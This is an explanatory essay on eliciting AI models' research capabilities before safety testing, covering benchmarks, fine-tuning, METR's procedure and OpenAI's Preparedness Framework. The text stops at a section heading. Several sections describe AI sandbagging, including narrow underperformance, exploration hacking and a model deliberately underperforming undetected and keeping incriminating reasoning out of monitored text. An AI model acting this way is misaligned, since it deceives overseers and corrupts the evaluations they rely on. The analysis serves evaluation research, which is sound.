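# Training AI models on research tasks before testing how well they can do AI research

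## What is measured, and what it means to train a model first

AI developers and outside evaluators test how well AI models can do machine learning research to measure their AI R&D capability, meaning how well they can build and improve AI systems. A model that is good at this work could help build its successors, and AI might then advance too quickly for the people responsible for overseeing it to keep up. In a typical test, the evaluator gives a model a computer, some data or code, a goal and a time limit, and then scores the result.

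A model may score low because it cannot do the work, or because the test did not get it to show an ability it has. In the second case, the tools may have been hard to use, or the model may have refused part of the task, given up early, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator has to say which explanation is right, and before that has to decide whether to test the model as it is or first train it on tasks like those in the test.

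*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, on research tasks built from five papers that leading conferences had honoured in 2025. The researchers deleted each paper's own method from its published code, left the datasets, scoring scripts and older baseline methods in place, and asked the agent to beat the baselines. It did so in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's published solution. On average, it finished 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The failures included impatience, poor use of time, overconfidence in weak hypotheses, trouble with running experiments in parallel, and running out of context (the amount of text a model can work with at once). Practice might cure impatience, but it seems unlikely to remove a hard limit on context. The score alone doesn't show how many of the failures practice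 could fix. Newer models would probably score higher, but their failures would pose the same problem.

### What the tests ask of a model

MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset. The agent reads the problem, writes code, trains a predictive model and submits its predictions. Its score depends on where those predictions would have placed on the competition's leaderboard, and researchers usually report the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. OpenAI now uses a revised set of 72 problems, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its current flagship model. The company kept the most informative of the old competitions and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026.

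RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, is closer to the daily work of a research engineer at an AI company. Its hand-made tasks are open-ended, so the agent tries to improve a score as much as it can, and there is no single right answer. According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, a run takes 8 to 32 hours on hardware with 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 24 hours and 24 gigabytes for MLE-bench.

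In MLGym, the agent starts from a baseline and has to improve it by proposing changes, running them and checking the results. A run takes about half an hour. Garikaparthi and colleagues object that many of MLGym's tasks are old enough that their solutions may be in models' training data, and that it has no human results for comparison. Both objections matter when a score is used as a measure of research ability.

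All of these are fairly small samples of AI R&D. OpenAI's current suite adds others, including PostTrainBench Lite, in which the agent does to a small model roughly what an evaluator might do to the agent. The agent receives an open model that has had only its basic training, and has five hours on one graphics processor to train it to do better on a named benchmark. The reward is the share of the gap the agent closes between the starting model's score and that of the maker's own finished version. If the starting model scores 20 and the finished version 60, an agent that reaches 50 earns (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. Another test in the suite requires the agent to speed up the training of a small language model, and OpenAI concedes that success on it does not demonstrate an ability to run pretraining at frontier scale.

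### What a score feeds into

Developers run these tests partly because their safety policies depend on the results. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this, an agent that surpasses human research scientists or a generational improvement in models (such as the step from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

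OpenAI requires stronger security controls at High, and at Critical it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

No benchmark measures either threshold directly, so deciding whether a model has crossed one takes judgement. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the level in question. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can decide that the model has reached that level, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. The committee also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were.

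In a case from September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, and places it below the indicative threshold for High. A single score doesn't show whether Astra would have exceeded that threshold with different elicitation.

These definitions date from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework.

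### Elicitation, from light to heavy

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do on a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test records and the score the same model could reach with more elicitation. If a model wins medals in 20% of competitions, but in 35% with better tools, the first test had a gap of at least 15 percentage points. The gap may have been larger, because further elicitation might have raised the score again. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

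Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same models performed very differently in different scaffolds.

One can arrange the options by how strongly they intervene:

1. The evaluator tests the released model, with the refusals and settings that an ordinary customer would meet.
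2. The evaluator tests a helpful-only model, a version whose developer trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and gives it a good scaffold.
3. Someone trains the model in acting as an agent generally, for example on software repair or web search, where it must take many steps and respond to what comes back.
4. Someone trains the model on tasks that resemble those in the test. This is task-specific training.
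5. Someone trains the model on the scored tasks themselves.

OpenAI's written policy is mostly at the second step. OpenAI says it tests models that almost never refuse, using the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because outsiders could then retrain the model themselves.

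Zhou and colleagues at Meta used a group of AI agents to invent new machine learning tasks with the same structure as a small number of real ones. For example, a problem about classifying pictures of animals might become one about spotting road damage. They trained on the invented tasks and tested on a reduced version of MLE-bench.

The third step is harder to identify for a current frontier system. OpenAI routinely trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, so a model like Astra has probably already had a good deal of general practice. An evaluator can usefully ask what general agent training would add to a small open model, but a frontier model's developer may have done most of that training before the test begins.

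The numbered list also obscures a difference between its items. A better scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training changes them, so a good score after training might come from an ability the model already had or from one it gained in training.

### How the training works

Zhou and colleagues describe a machine learning task as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the model has a history $h_t$, which consists of the task description, the available tools, and every action and result so far. It produces an action $a_t$, usually code. The computer runs the code and adds the output or error message to the history. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the step limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

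Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example solutions or transcripts. For a transcript of $T$ steps, the training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the transcript's action at that point. In plain words, SFT raises the probability of each step in a good transcript. Small changes compound over a long task. A model that gives each of ten correct steps a probability of 0.9 will produce all ten about 35% of the time; at 0.99 per step, the figure is about 90%. The weakness of the method is that it can only push towards whatever the transcripts contain. If the model had a better way of doing the task, one that suits it and would not occur to a person, imitation gives it no reason to use it.

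Reinforcement learning (RL) works from scores instead. The model attempts tasks, and the training makes attempts that score well more likely. Zhou and colleagues use a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares them with one another. Each attempt $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

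the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take four attempts at a Kaggle-style problem. Two crash and earn 0, one produces a mediocre submission and earns 0.5, and one does everything right and earns 1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.415, which gives:

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
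| Crashed | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Mediocre submission | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Full success | 1 | 0.625 | 1.51 |

The update then raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To prevent sudden, large changes to the model, the algorithm clips the effect of any single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

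The mediocre attempt is reinforced only because the rest of the group did worse. If all four attempts crash, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the task. RL of this kind therefore works only if the model sometimes succeeds or can earn partial credit. Zhou and colleagues give partial credit by setting a series of increasingly difficult milestones for each task, starting with the scores of simple baseline methods.

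Another difficulty is that the reward comes only at the end, after what may be dozens of actions. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any mistakes the agent later recovered from. This tends to average out over enough attempts, but research tasks are slow and expensive to run.

The formulas hold for a model of any size, but Zhou and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and included no frontier systems in their study.

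### Why evaluators hold tasks back

If developers tune a model on the same tasks they use to score it, the score partly measures how well the model remembers those tasks. The usual remedy is to improve the elicitation on a development set and report the score on a separate test set. This applies to scaffolds as well as weights, because someone who rewrites a prompt twenty times while watching one score will also fit the prompt to those tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues tuned their agent's prompts, tools and handling of context on three tasks and scored it on five others.

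How similar the development and test tasks should be is a matter of judgement. If they are nearly identical, training on the development tasks is effectively the same as the fifth step. If they have little in common, the training may not carry over, and a low score will be as hard to interpret as before. The separation between the two sets can also be slightly incomplete. OpenAI's revised MLE-bench, for example, lets the agent submit up to three times and see its test-set result after each submission, as a Kaggle competitor might, so the agent can do a little tuning on the test itself.

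Splitting the tasks does not help if the answers were in the model's original training data. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because these had probably appeared after the training data for the leading models of the time was collected. But the training data for a model built in 2026 may well include all five papers and their solutions.

Evaluators disagree about how much of this work to do before they trust a score. Some train the model on tasks similar to those in the test, then score it on held-out tasks. Others give a helpful-only model a good scaffold and test it without task-specific training. A third group measures the model in ordinary use, by how much it contributes to the work of people who already do AI research with it.

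## The case for training on similar tasks before testing

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, helped lead the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and worked on tests of AI R&D. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he argues that developers don't test some of the versions that matter most, those specially trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. His example is the design of new biological weapons, but the reasoning applies equally well to AI research. If a company never builds the specialised version, it doesn't know how good that version would be and will underestimate the risk.

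Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was blunter in reply to Adler. When his team began work on such tests in 2022, he told colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning did not eventually become an important part of them. They agreed, and said they would use weaker methods for now. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a little sad to learn that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. He was presumably worried about false reassurance, since people can relax after seeing a low score from a model that was not fine-tuned, when they would have stayed cautious with no score at all.

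Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because people later build better scaffolds. Adler largely accepted this, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. Asking a company to test a version it already has is a much smaller request than asking it to build one to test.

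*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compared what seven companies had published about their methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only models, but neither reported fine-tuning for particular domains or tasks. The Institute found no mention of either practice from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no relevant tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Companies may do more than they publish, and the comparison is now more than a year old. Adler had credited only OpenAI with a commitment to test task-specific versions, but doubted that it was following through. OpenAI's April 2025 framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, a change Adler criticised, according to Fortune (2025).

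Some people who want better elicitation ask for less than Adler does. They would have developers train the model to act as an agent, remove its refusals, give it good tools and fix obvious failures, and they consider further training on similar tasks a bonus. On this view, weak elicitation is acceptable if the developer leaves a large enough margin between the measured score and the score it would consider worrying. That margin is hard to choose because the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. Others object to calling the further training a bonus. They argue that machine learning researchers have long fine-tuned general models on a task to find out how well the models can do it, so an evaluator who skips this step leaves out a standard measurement.

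### Who is able to retrain the model

How much an evaluator should train a model before testing it depends on who else might train it. Someone who misuses a model through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's servers, can write clever prompts and build a scaffold but can't freely change the weights. Some developers do sell limited fine-tuning. A test with good prompts and tools therefore covers most of what such a person could achieve.

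The developer's own staff are best placed to use a model to build its successor, because they have the weights, the computers and a commercial reason to make the model better at research. In its March 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR lists modification by lab employees, theft of the weights and open release among the reasons to measure what a model can do after some enhancement. Staff can also start using a model well before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for independent experts to scrutinise how developers handle the risks from models they build in secret.

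An evaluator who trains a model to find out what somebody else could do with it should be at least as skilled as that person. This is feasible if the person is a lone criminal. But an outside evaluator with a few weeks and a modest budget will almost certainly fall short of researchers at a leading AI company, so the score after training is still only a lower bound on what those researchers could get the model to do.

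The same facts also weaken the case for training first. Staff with such a strong interest in a model that is good at research have probably trained it for that already, so more training on similar tasks might add little.

### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines give two further reasons for working on a model before scoring it. If a developer releases a model widely, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of its underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that harder to do.

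METR wanted to estimate the performance a moderate effort could achieve without requiring the evaluator to make all of that effort. Its procedure therefore combines training with a correction for failures that training would easily have fixed.

The evaluator begins by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see their output, and keep track of a task too long for its context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the best-performing one. The resulting agent should be no worse at these basics than earlier generations of models.

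The evaluator then runs the agent on the development set, finds the main causes of failure, tries to fix them and runs it again. METR sorts the failures into three kinds. *Spurious* failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. *Real* failures have no obvious fix. *Trade-offs* are easy to fix on one task, but the same fix may do harm on others.

Suppose the agent has eight hours on one GPU to fine-tune a small language model for a maths benchmark. It passes if it closes half the gap between the starting model's score and that of the developer's finished version.

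In one run, the agent trains for forty minutes and submits the result unchecked, with more than seven hours left. This is a spurious failure. A scaffold that displays the remaining time and reminds the agent to check its work would prevent it here and in almost all other cases. METR tells evaluators to correct such failures, even on the test set, by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, intervening and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.

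In another run, the small model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on the benchmark, because it is memorising the examples. The agent decides that the model needs more training and continues until time runs out. This is a real failure, because the agent has misunderstood a technical idea and a general reminder would not correct that. The evaluator should make a serious effort to fix the problem on the development set, with training or better tools. If the agent makes the same mistake on the test set, the evaluator should count it as a failure.

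In a third run, the agent tries out every change on a small sample before committing to it, and has no time left for the main training run. Telling it to check less would fix this run, but on another task one unnoticed bug might waste all eight hours. For trade-offs like this, METR lets the evaluator either patch the failure wherever it appears, including on the test set, or work on it in development and then accept whatever failures remain.

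In practice it can be hard to tell a bad habit from a missing ability, and METR offers some ways to do it. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to notice and correct a bad habit, and the errors it causes should mostly go in the same direction. If the agent always expects training to take twice as long as it does, one sentence in the prompt may be enough to fix the problem. If it guesses far too high on some runs and far too low on others, it probably can't estimate training times, and METR would treat the failure as a missing ability.

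Adler gave a similar example in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. GPT-3.5, and sometimes GPT-4, would misplace brackets when writing JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. A test that rejected such answers would have recorded a failure even if the model understood the task. Simple software could have corrected the brackets.

How an evaluator sorts failed runs can change the score a lot. Suppose that out of twenty runs, eight pass, five fail for spurious reasons, three fail because of trade-offs and four are real failures. The raw score is 40%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 65%, and patching the trade-offs as well could raise it to 80%, with no change in the model's ability. Counting a failed run as a success is also generous, since an agent that gets past one problem may run into another. METR therefore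 wants an explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can read the transcripts and check the sorting.

The evaluator stops working on the development set after dealing with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They can stop earlier if they have addressed the five biggest causes of failure and new ones keep appearing.

Overfitting is a danger throughout. If the agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, and especially if it fails in different ways on the two, METR suspects that the evaluator has fitted the agent to the development tasks. The remedy is to try a less heavily fitted agent as well, because the extra work may have *lowered* the test score. Other warning signs concern the tasks or the evaluator:

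- Scores on one task that jump about, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous, that the software sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess pays off.
- Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.
- A total that falls substantially after the evaluator has removed or repeated some runs is evidence of gaming.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR doesn't require them to rule out that another team might find a way after trying a hundred ideas. It would like a second team to try, which would test the declaration directly.

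METR called all this "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and had no experiments to confirm that failures fall naturally into these three kinds or respond to fixes as it expected. In notes accompanying the guidelines, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, though correcting failures by hand might take a lot of labour. It acknowledged that the method could underestimate a model whose weaknesses never appear as distinct failures, or overestimate one if evaluators excuse too many failures.

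The following year, METR reviewed training that the developer had done itself. OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone with enough computing power retrain it. OpenAI fine-tuned the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it could reach the High threshold. METR (2025) examined the method and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

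The review shows that a developer can train a model before testing it and let outsiders criticise the work before release. It is weaker evidence for AI R&D, because OpenAI was concerned with misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also does not show how much similar training would improve a closed frontier model that its developer had already trained extensively for research.

### Whether training would remove sandbagging

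METR's sorting depends on being able to see why a run failed. A model that is sandbagging could make mistakes that look like real failures, and under METR's rules those would stand. Adler has since suggested that task-specific fine-tuning may be a way to reduce sandbagging. Safety researchers have broken the argument for this into premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
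2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Where the training penalises underperformance, it removes it, and the improvement carries over to the test.

If all three hold, a model that still scores low after training probably lacks the ability. Each of them can fail.

The usual support for the first premise is a random split. If evaluators randomly assign tasks to the training and test sets, the model should behave in much the same way on both. This works with large numbers of tasks, but good research tasks are expensive, so evaluators may have only a few. Suppose there are ten, split evenly, and the model sandbags only on the one that involves speeding up pretraining. There is a 50% chance that this task falls in the test set, in which case training does not address the sandbagging. If the model sandbags on two of the ten, there is still a 22% chance that both fall in the test set.

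Evaluators may also make the training tasks different from the test tasks on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the skill they want to measure. The more the tasks differ, the easier it is for a model to do its best in training and hold back on the test.

SFT creates another difference between training and testing, because the model trains on text that somebody else wrote but writes its own in the test. A model that can recognise its own writing could imitate an expert faithfully in training and still sandbag in the test. Evaluators can make this harder by mixing human steps into the model's transcripts at irregular points. They can also check whether the model is much better at predicting good steps than at producing them, which would be suspicious.

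If a model sandbagged on every kind of research, ordinary training would tend to remove the sandbagging, because many engineers are working to make the model good at research. Broad sandbagging is therefore less likely for AI R&D than for an ability that nobody is trying to improve. Sandbagging probably has to be narrow to survive, but low scores on a few tasks would look odd beside high scores on similar ones. These arguments are less reassuring about narrow sandbagging on a few important tasks, particularly where evaluators can't predict what a normal score would be.

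The second premise can fail with SFT, which only trains a model to imitate its examples. On RE-Bench, AI agents call the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts do. An agent can write many variants of a program and keep the one that scores best, while a person is more likely to think for longer between attempts. If evaluators train the agent to imitate the human transcripts, it may learn to check its score less often and do worse, so a low score could be caused by the training itself.

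RL avoids the problem when a computer can measure success, as it can for the speed of a program or the accuracy of a trained model. The agent can call the scorer as often as it likes, and the training rewards whatever works. Other parts of research are harder to score. Human graders judging a research idea may not notice that the model held back a better one. So this premise is fairly secure for benchmark tasks with a numerical score, but less so for choosing what to research.

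The third premise looks plausible for simple sandbagging. A model that has learned to do badly when it recognises a test may need only a few training examples to stop, much as removing refusals takes few examples. But if the model sandbags on only one training task in a hundred, fixing this barely changes its average loss, so training may leave the sandbagging in place. A separate worry is that a model might be able to learn from experience during a month-long project, although nobody has trained it on projects of that length. Evaluators might then be unable to train it to display that ability on demand.

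A model trained with RL could avoid trying the strategies that would reveal its ability, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. If it uses the same mediocre method every time, all its attempts get the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce. A researcher who suspects this can tell the model to try a specific better strategy and check that it does so competently. This works only if the researcher can think of the strategy, which becomes harder as models become better at research than the people testing them.

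Experiments can partly answer whether training removes sandbagging. Researchers can build a model that underperforms and see whether training recovers the hidden ability. One example is a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when its prompt contains a password. If training recovered several different kinds of hidden ability, that would be good evidence for the third premise. But researchers know what such a model can do because they have seen it perform at full strength. When a frontier model scores low on a research task after training, they may have no full-strength performance to compare the score with.

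## The case for testing a helpful-only model without task training

An evaluator can also skip task-specific training, give a helpful-only model the best scaffold available, and accept its score as a reasonable estimate of what it can do. The developer can then use the same model for tests of biology, hacking, persuasion and AI research, instead of training a new version for each. The evaluator also doesn't have to ask whether task-specific training taught the model the skill being tested.

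### How developers make a helpful-only model

A language model first learns to predict text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. As part of this later training, the developer teaches the version for customers to refuse harmful requests. To make a helpful-only version, the developer can leave out the refusals and reward useful answers to every request, or train a finished model to stop refusing. OpenAI doesn't prescribe a method in its 2025 framework, but notes that keeping refusals negligible may require a separate variant of the model.

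Evaluators can hardly do without a helpful-only model for some tests. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The production version kept refusing, so its results gave no information about its ability. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. However, removing refusals doesn't fix a weak test. In September, the helpful-only version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people.

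Making a model helpful-only also leaves most of its working habits unchanged. The GPT-5 agent's impatience in ResearchGym, for example, had nothing to do with refusals, and a helpful-only version would presumably have been just as impatient. Sandbagging aimed at a few particular tests could also remain.

### Why an evaluator might stop there

Elicitation can guard against two kinds of surprise. The first is that people may improve a model after the test, with better prompts or more training. The second is that an unchanged model may do better in real use than it did in the test, because something about the test held it back. The argument for stopping at a helpful-only model is mainly about the second kind.

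The evaluator first lists the ways the model might plausibly score below its ability. It might still be reluctant to do dangerous work after training meant to remove that reluctance. It might imitate people, having learned from human text, when another approach would suit it better. It might also sandbag. The evaluator then asks whether each behaviour would also appear during helpful-only training. If so, the training would penalise it and mostly remove it. The remaining possibility is that the model underperforms in the test and almost nowhere else, and the evaluator needs separate evidence that this is unlikely.

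Reluctance is the easiest problem for helpful-only training to fix. If a model gives half-hearted answers whenever a task looks dangerous, the developer can mix some dangerous tasks into the training and reward complete answers. Half-hearted answers then earn less reward, so the training discourages them in general. Without an unusual cause, the model is unlikely to keep giving them on one benchmark after it has stopped everywhere else.

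The list is a weak point, since nobody can prove that it is complete. Deciding what counts as broad is also a problem. An agent that stops forty minutes into an eight-hour task shows a very general habit. But if its helpful-only training consisted of short requests, it was never penalized for stopping early, and it will still have the habit when it is tested. The objection is weaker for a frontier model whose developer has already trained it on long tasks, though outsiders usually don't know how long those tasks were.

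Imitation is also harder to deal with than reluctance. A model might plan a project as a person would, setting aside two weeks for a job it could finish in an hour, or carefully developing one idea when it would do better to try fifty. The agents on RE-Bench scored their work frequently, so they had evidently avoided some of this imitation. Helpful-only training may not remove the rest if people write the example answers or rate the model's plans, because they may give a good rating to a plan that looks sensible for a person.

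At the start of 2025, it was reasonable to think that models weren't capable of narrow sandbagging, and therefore that testing a helpful-only model with good prompts was enough. That is much harder to believe now. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

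OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. So there is good evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, but little evidence that it does so without being told to. Still, evaluators who could once argue that a model was unable to sandbag must now argue that it wouldn't, even though models can often tell when they are being tested.

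Evaluators can look for sandbagging in how scores change from one model to the next. If each new model in a family gained about ten points on a research test, and the latest gained only one, evaluators should find out why. A model would have trouble sandbagging by exactly the amount that keeps the trend smooth, particularly if it was the first to try. But many abilities improve in jumps, so an unusual score may not be a sign of sandbagging.

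They can also read the transcripts. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including runs by two partly trained snapshots, the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of the check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He describes Anthropic as arguing that a model might not always put such behaviour into words, but would be unlikely never to do so. He doubts that anyone should rely on this continuing, and suspects that it would fail just when the problem became serious.

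As an invented example, suppose a model mentions its sandbagging in 1% of the transcripts in which it sandbags, and the grader notices every mention. If the model sandbags in 300 of 1,000 transcripts, the chance of finding at least one mention is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. If it sandbags in only 20, the chance is about 18%. So the check would probably catch broad sandbagging, which helpful-only training tends to remove anyway, but miss narrow sandbagging. A model as good as Astra at controlling its written reasoning could mention its sandbagging in far fewer than 1% of those transcripts.

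OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a "research category", a risk that OpenAI studies but does not yet track the way it tracks cybersecurity. If sandbagging undermines a test, OpenAI would either find elicitation that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Task-specific training is an obvious candidate for such elicitation, so an evaluator who starts with a helpful-only model and then has reason to suspect sandbagging may end up training it after all.

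### What the variant adds on research tasks

How much a helpful-only model improves on the production version depends largely on how often the production version refuses. Let $r$ be the share of test tasks that the production version refuses, and $p$ its success rate on the tasks it attempts. Its score is

$$(1 - r)\,p.$$

A helpful-only version with the same skill attempts everything and scores $p$, so the gain is $rp$.

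If the production version of a model refuses 90% of the tasks in a biology test and succeeds at half of the rest, it scores 5%, while a helpful-only version that attempts every task with the same success rate scores 50%. If the production version refuses only 2% of the tasks in a machine learning test, again with the same success rate, it scores 49% and the helpful-only version scores 50%. These figures are made up, but the difference between the two cases is probably real, because a model has little reason to refuse to clean a dataset, fix a training script or try a different learning rate. On the 41 research bugs that OpenAI gave Astra, a refusal rate of 2% would affect fewer than one bug on average.

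The calculation assumes that the two versions are equally skilled, and they may not be. The developer might make the helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot that missed the last rounds of training in coding, or might damage some other skill while training the refusals away. Call the helpful-only version's success rate $q$. It outscores the production version only if

$$q > (1 - r)\,p.$$

In the biology example, the helpful-only version scores higher than the version on sale as long as $q$ is above 5%, so it could lose most of its skill and still be the better one to test. In the machine learning example, $q$ has to be above 49%. If making the helpful-only version lowered its success rate from 50% to 47%, it would do worse than the version on sale, and an evaluator who tested only the helpful-only version would underestimate the model.

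The evaluator should therefore run both versions on research tasks and use the higher score, as METR's rule about choosing the best-performing version also implies. If a developer published both scores on the same tasks, with a count of refusals, outsiders could use measured values for $r$, $p$ and $q$ instead of guesses.

Some AI research does provoke refusals. Safety researchers train small models to deceive people or give dangerous advice, in order to study how to prevent it. Others write attacks on a model's safeguards, or build hacking tasks for it to practise on. Refusals may also depend on who is asking. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses) from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. On such work, a production model's score might depend heavily on which account the evaluator used. A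 helpful-only version would remove that source of error.

The formula for the gain also leaves out quiet reluctance. A model that accepts a task but deliberately does it badly, or makes little effort, has a lower $p$ and the same $r$. If models held back like this on tasks that would help build a more powerful successor, removing the reluctance could raise research scores by much more than the number of open refusals suggests. This is a good reason to keep a helpful-only version in the comparison even when the production version refuses nothing.

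### How OpenAI's policy changed

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to go further than removing refusals. It wanted to know the risk from the "worst known case", a version adapted to the danger under test. It would test base models with tailored prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse and left without safeguards. It reasoned that fine-tuning for one field may bring out abilities that a general model doesn't show, and that abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

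AI research was a slightly awkward fit for this plan. A company that uses its own model to speed up its own research isn't misusing it in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had also placed AI R&D in a broader category called model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, so a version fine-tuned for that category might have been trained on something quite different from research. Still, OpenAI meant the plan to cover every risk category, and it defined the "High" level of model autonomy partly in terms of open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase. Developers could fine-tune a model on tasks of that kind.

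OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. According to the *o3 mini system card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended a risk level for the version without safety mitigations. Leaving out the mitigations keeps the model from refusing tasks, but adapting a model to one field, as the 2023 plan required, is a further step.

OpenAI replaced the 2023 document in April 2025. The two differ on several points that affect elicitation:

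| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version under test | Base models with tailored prompts, and fine-tuned versions without safeguards | A version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and best available scaffold |
| Task-specific training | Part of the plan for each risk category | An example of what to add if OpenAI will release the weights |
| What the test should approximate | The "worst known case" | The most that OpenAI expects someone misusing the model to achieve |
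| Place of AI R&D | Part of "model autonomy" | A separate category, "AI self-improvement" |
| Timing | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |

OpenAI thus gave AI research its own category in the same revision in which it dropped its general plan to fine-tune. In its list of changes, OpenAI says the new text gives more detail on elicitation and makes clear that the company will consider a range of techniques. The new wording supports Adler's criticism, because fine-tuning was a commitment and is now an example of a technique OpenAI might use. The Safety Advisory Group can still ask for fine-tuning as part of a deeper investigation, but it is not required to.

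Speed may have been part of the reason. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. Fine-tuning a separate version for every category before every release would be hard to fit into that schedule.

In the framework itself, OpenAI's reason is that elicitation should match expected access. Its decision to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights was consistent with this. OpenAI also says that letting customers fine-tune an existing model may require a new assessment. The rule seems reasonable for biology or hacking by outsiders, provided that OpenAI describes the outsiders correctly.

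In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named dangers that the company can measure. A rule that ties elicitation to a particular adversary has a similar weakness, because it gives no clear answer when the danger doesn't come from an adversary.

### When the developer is the user

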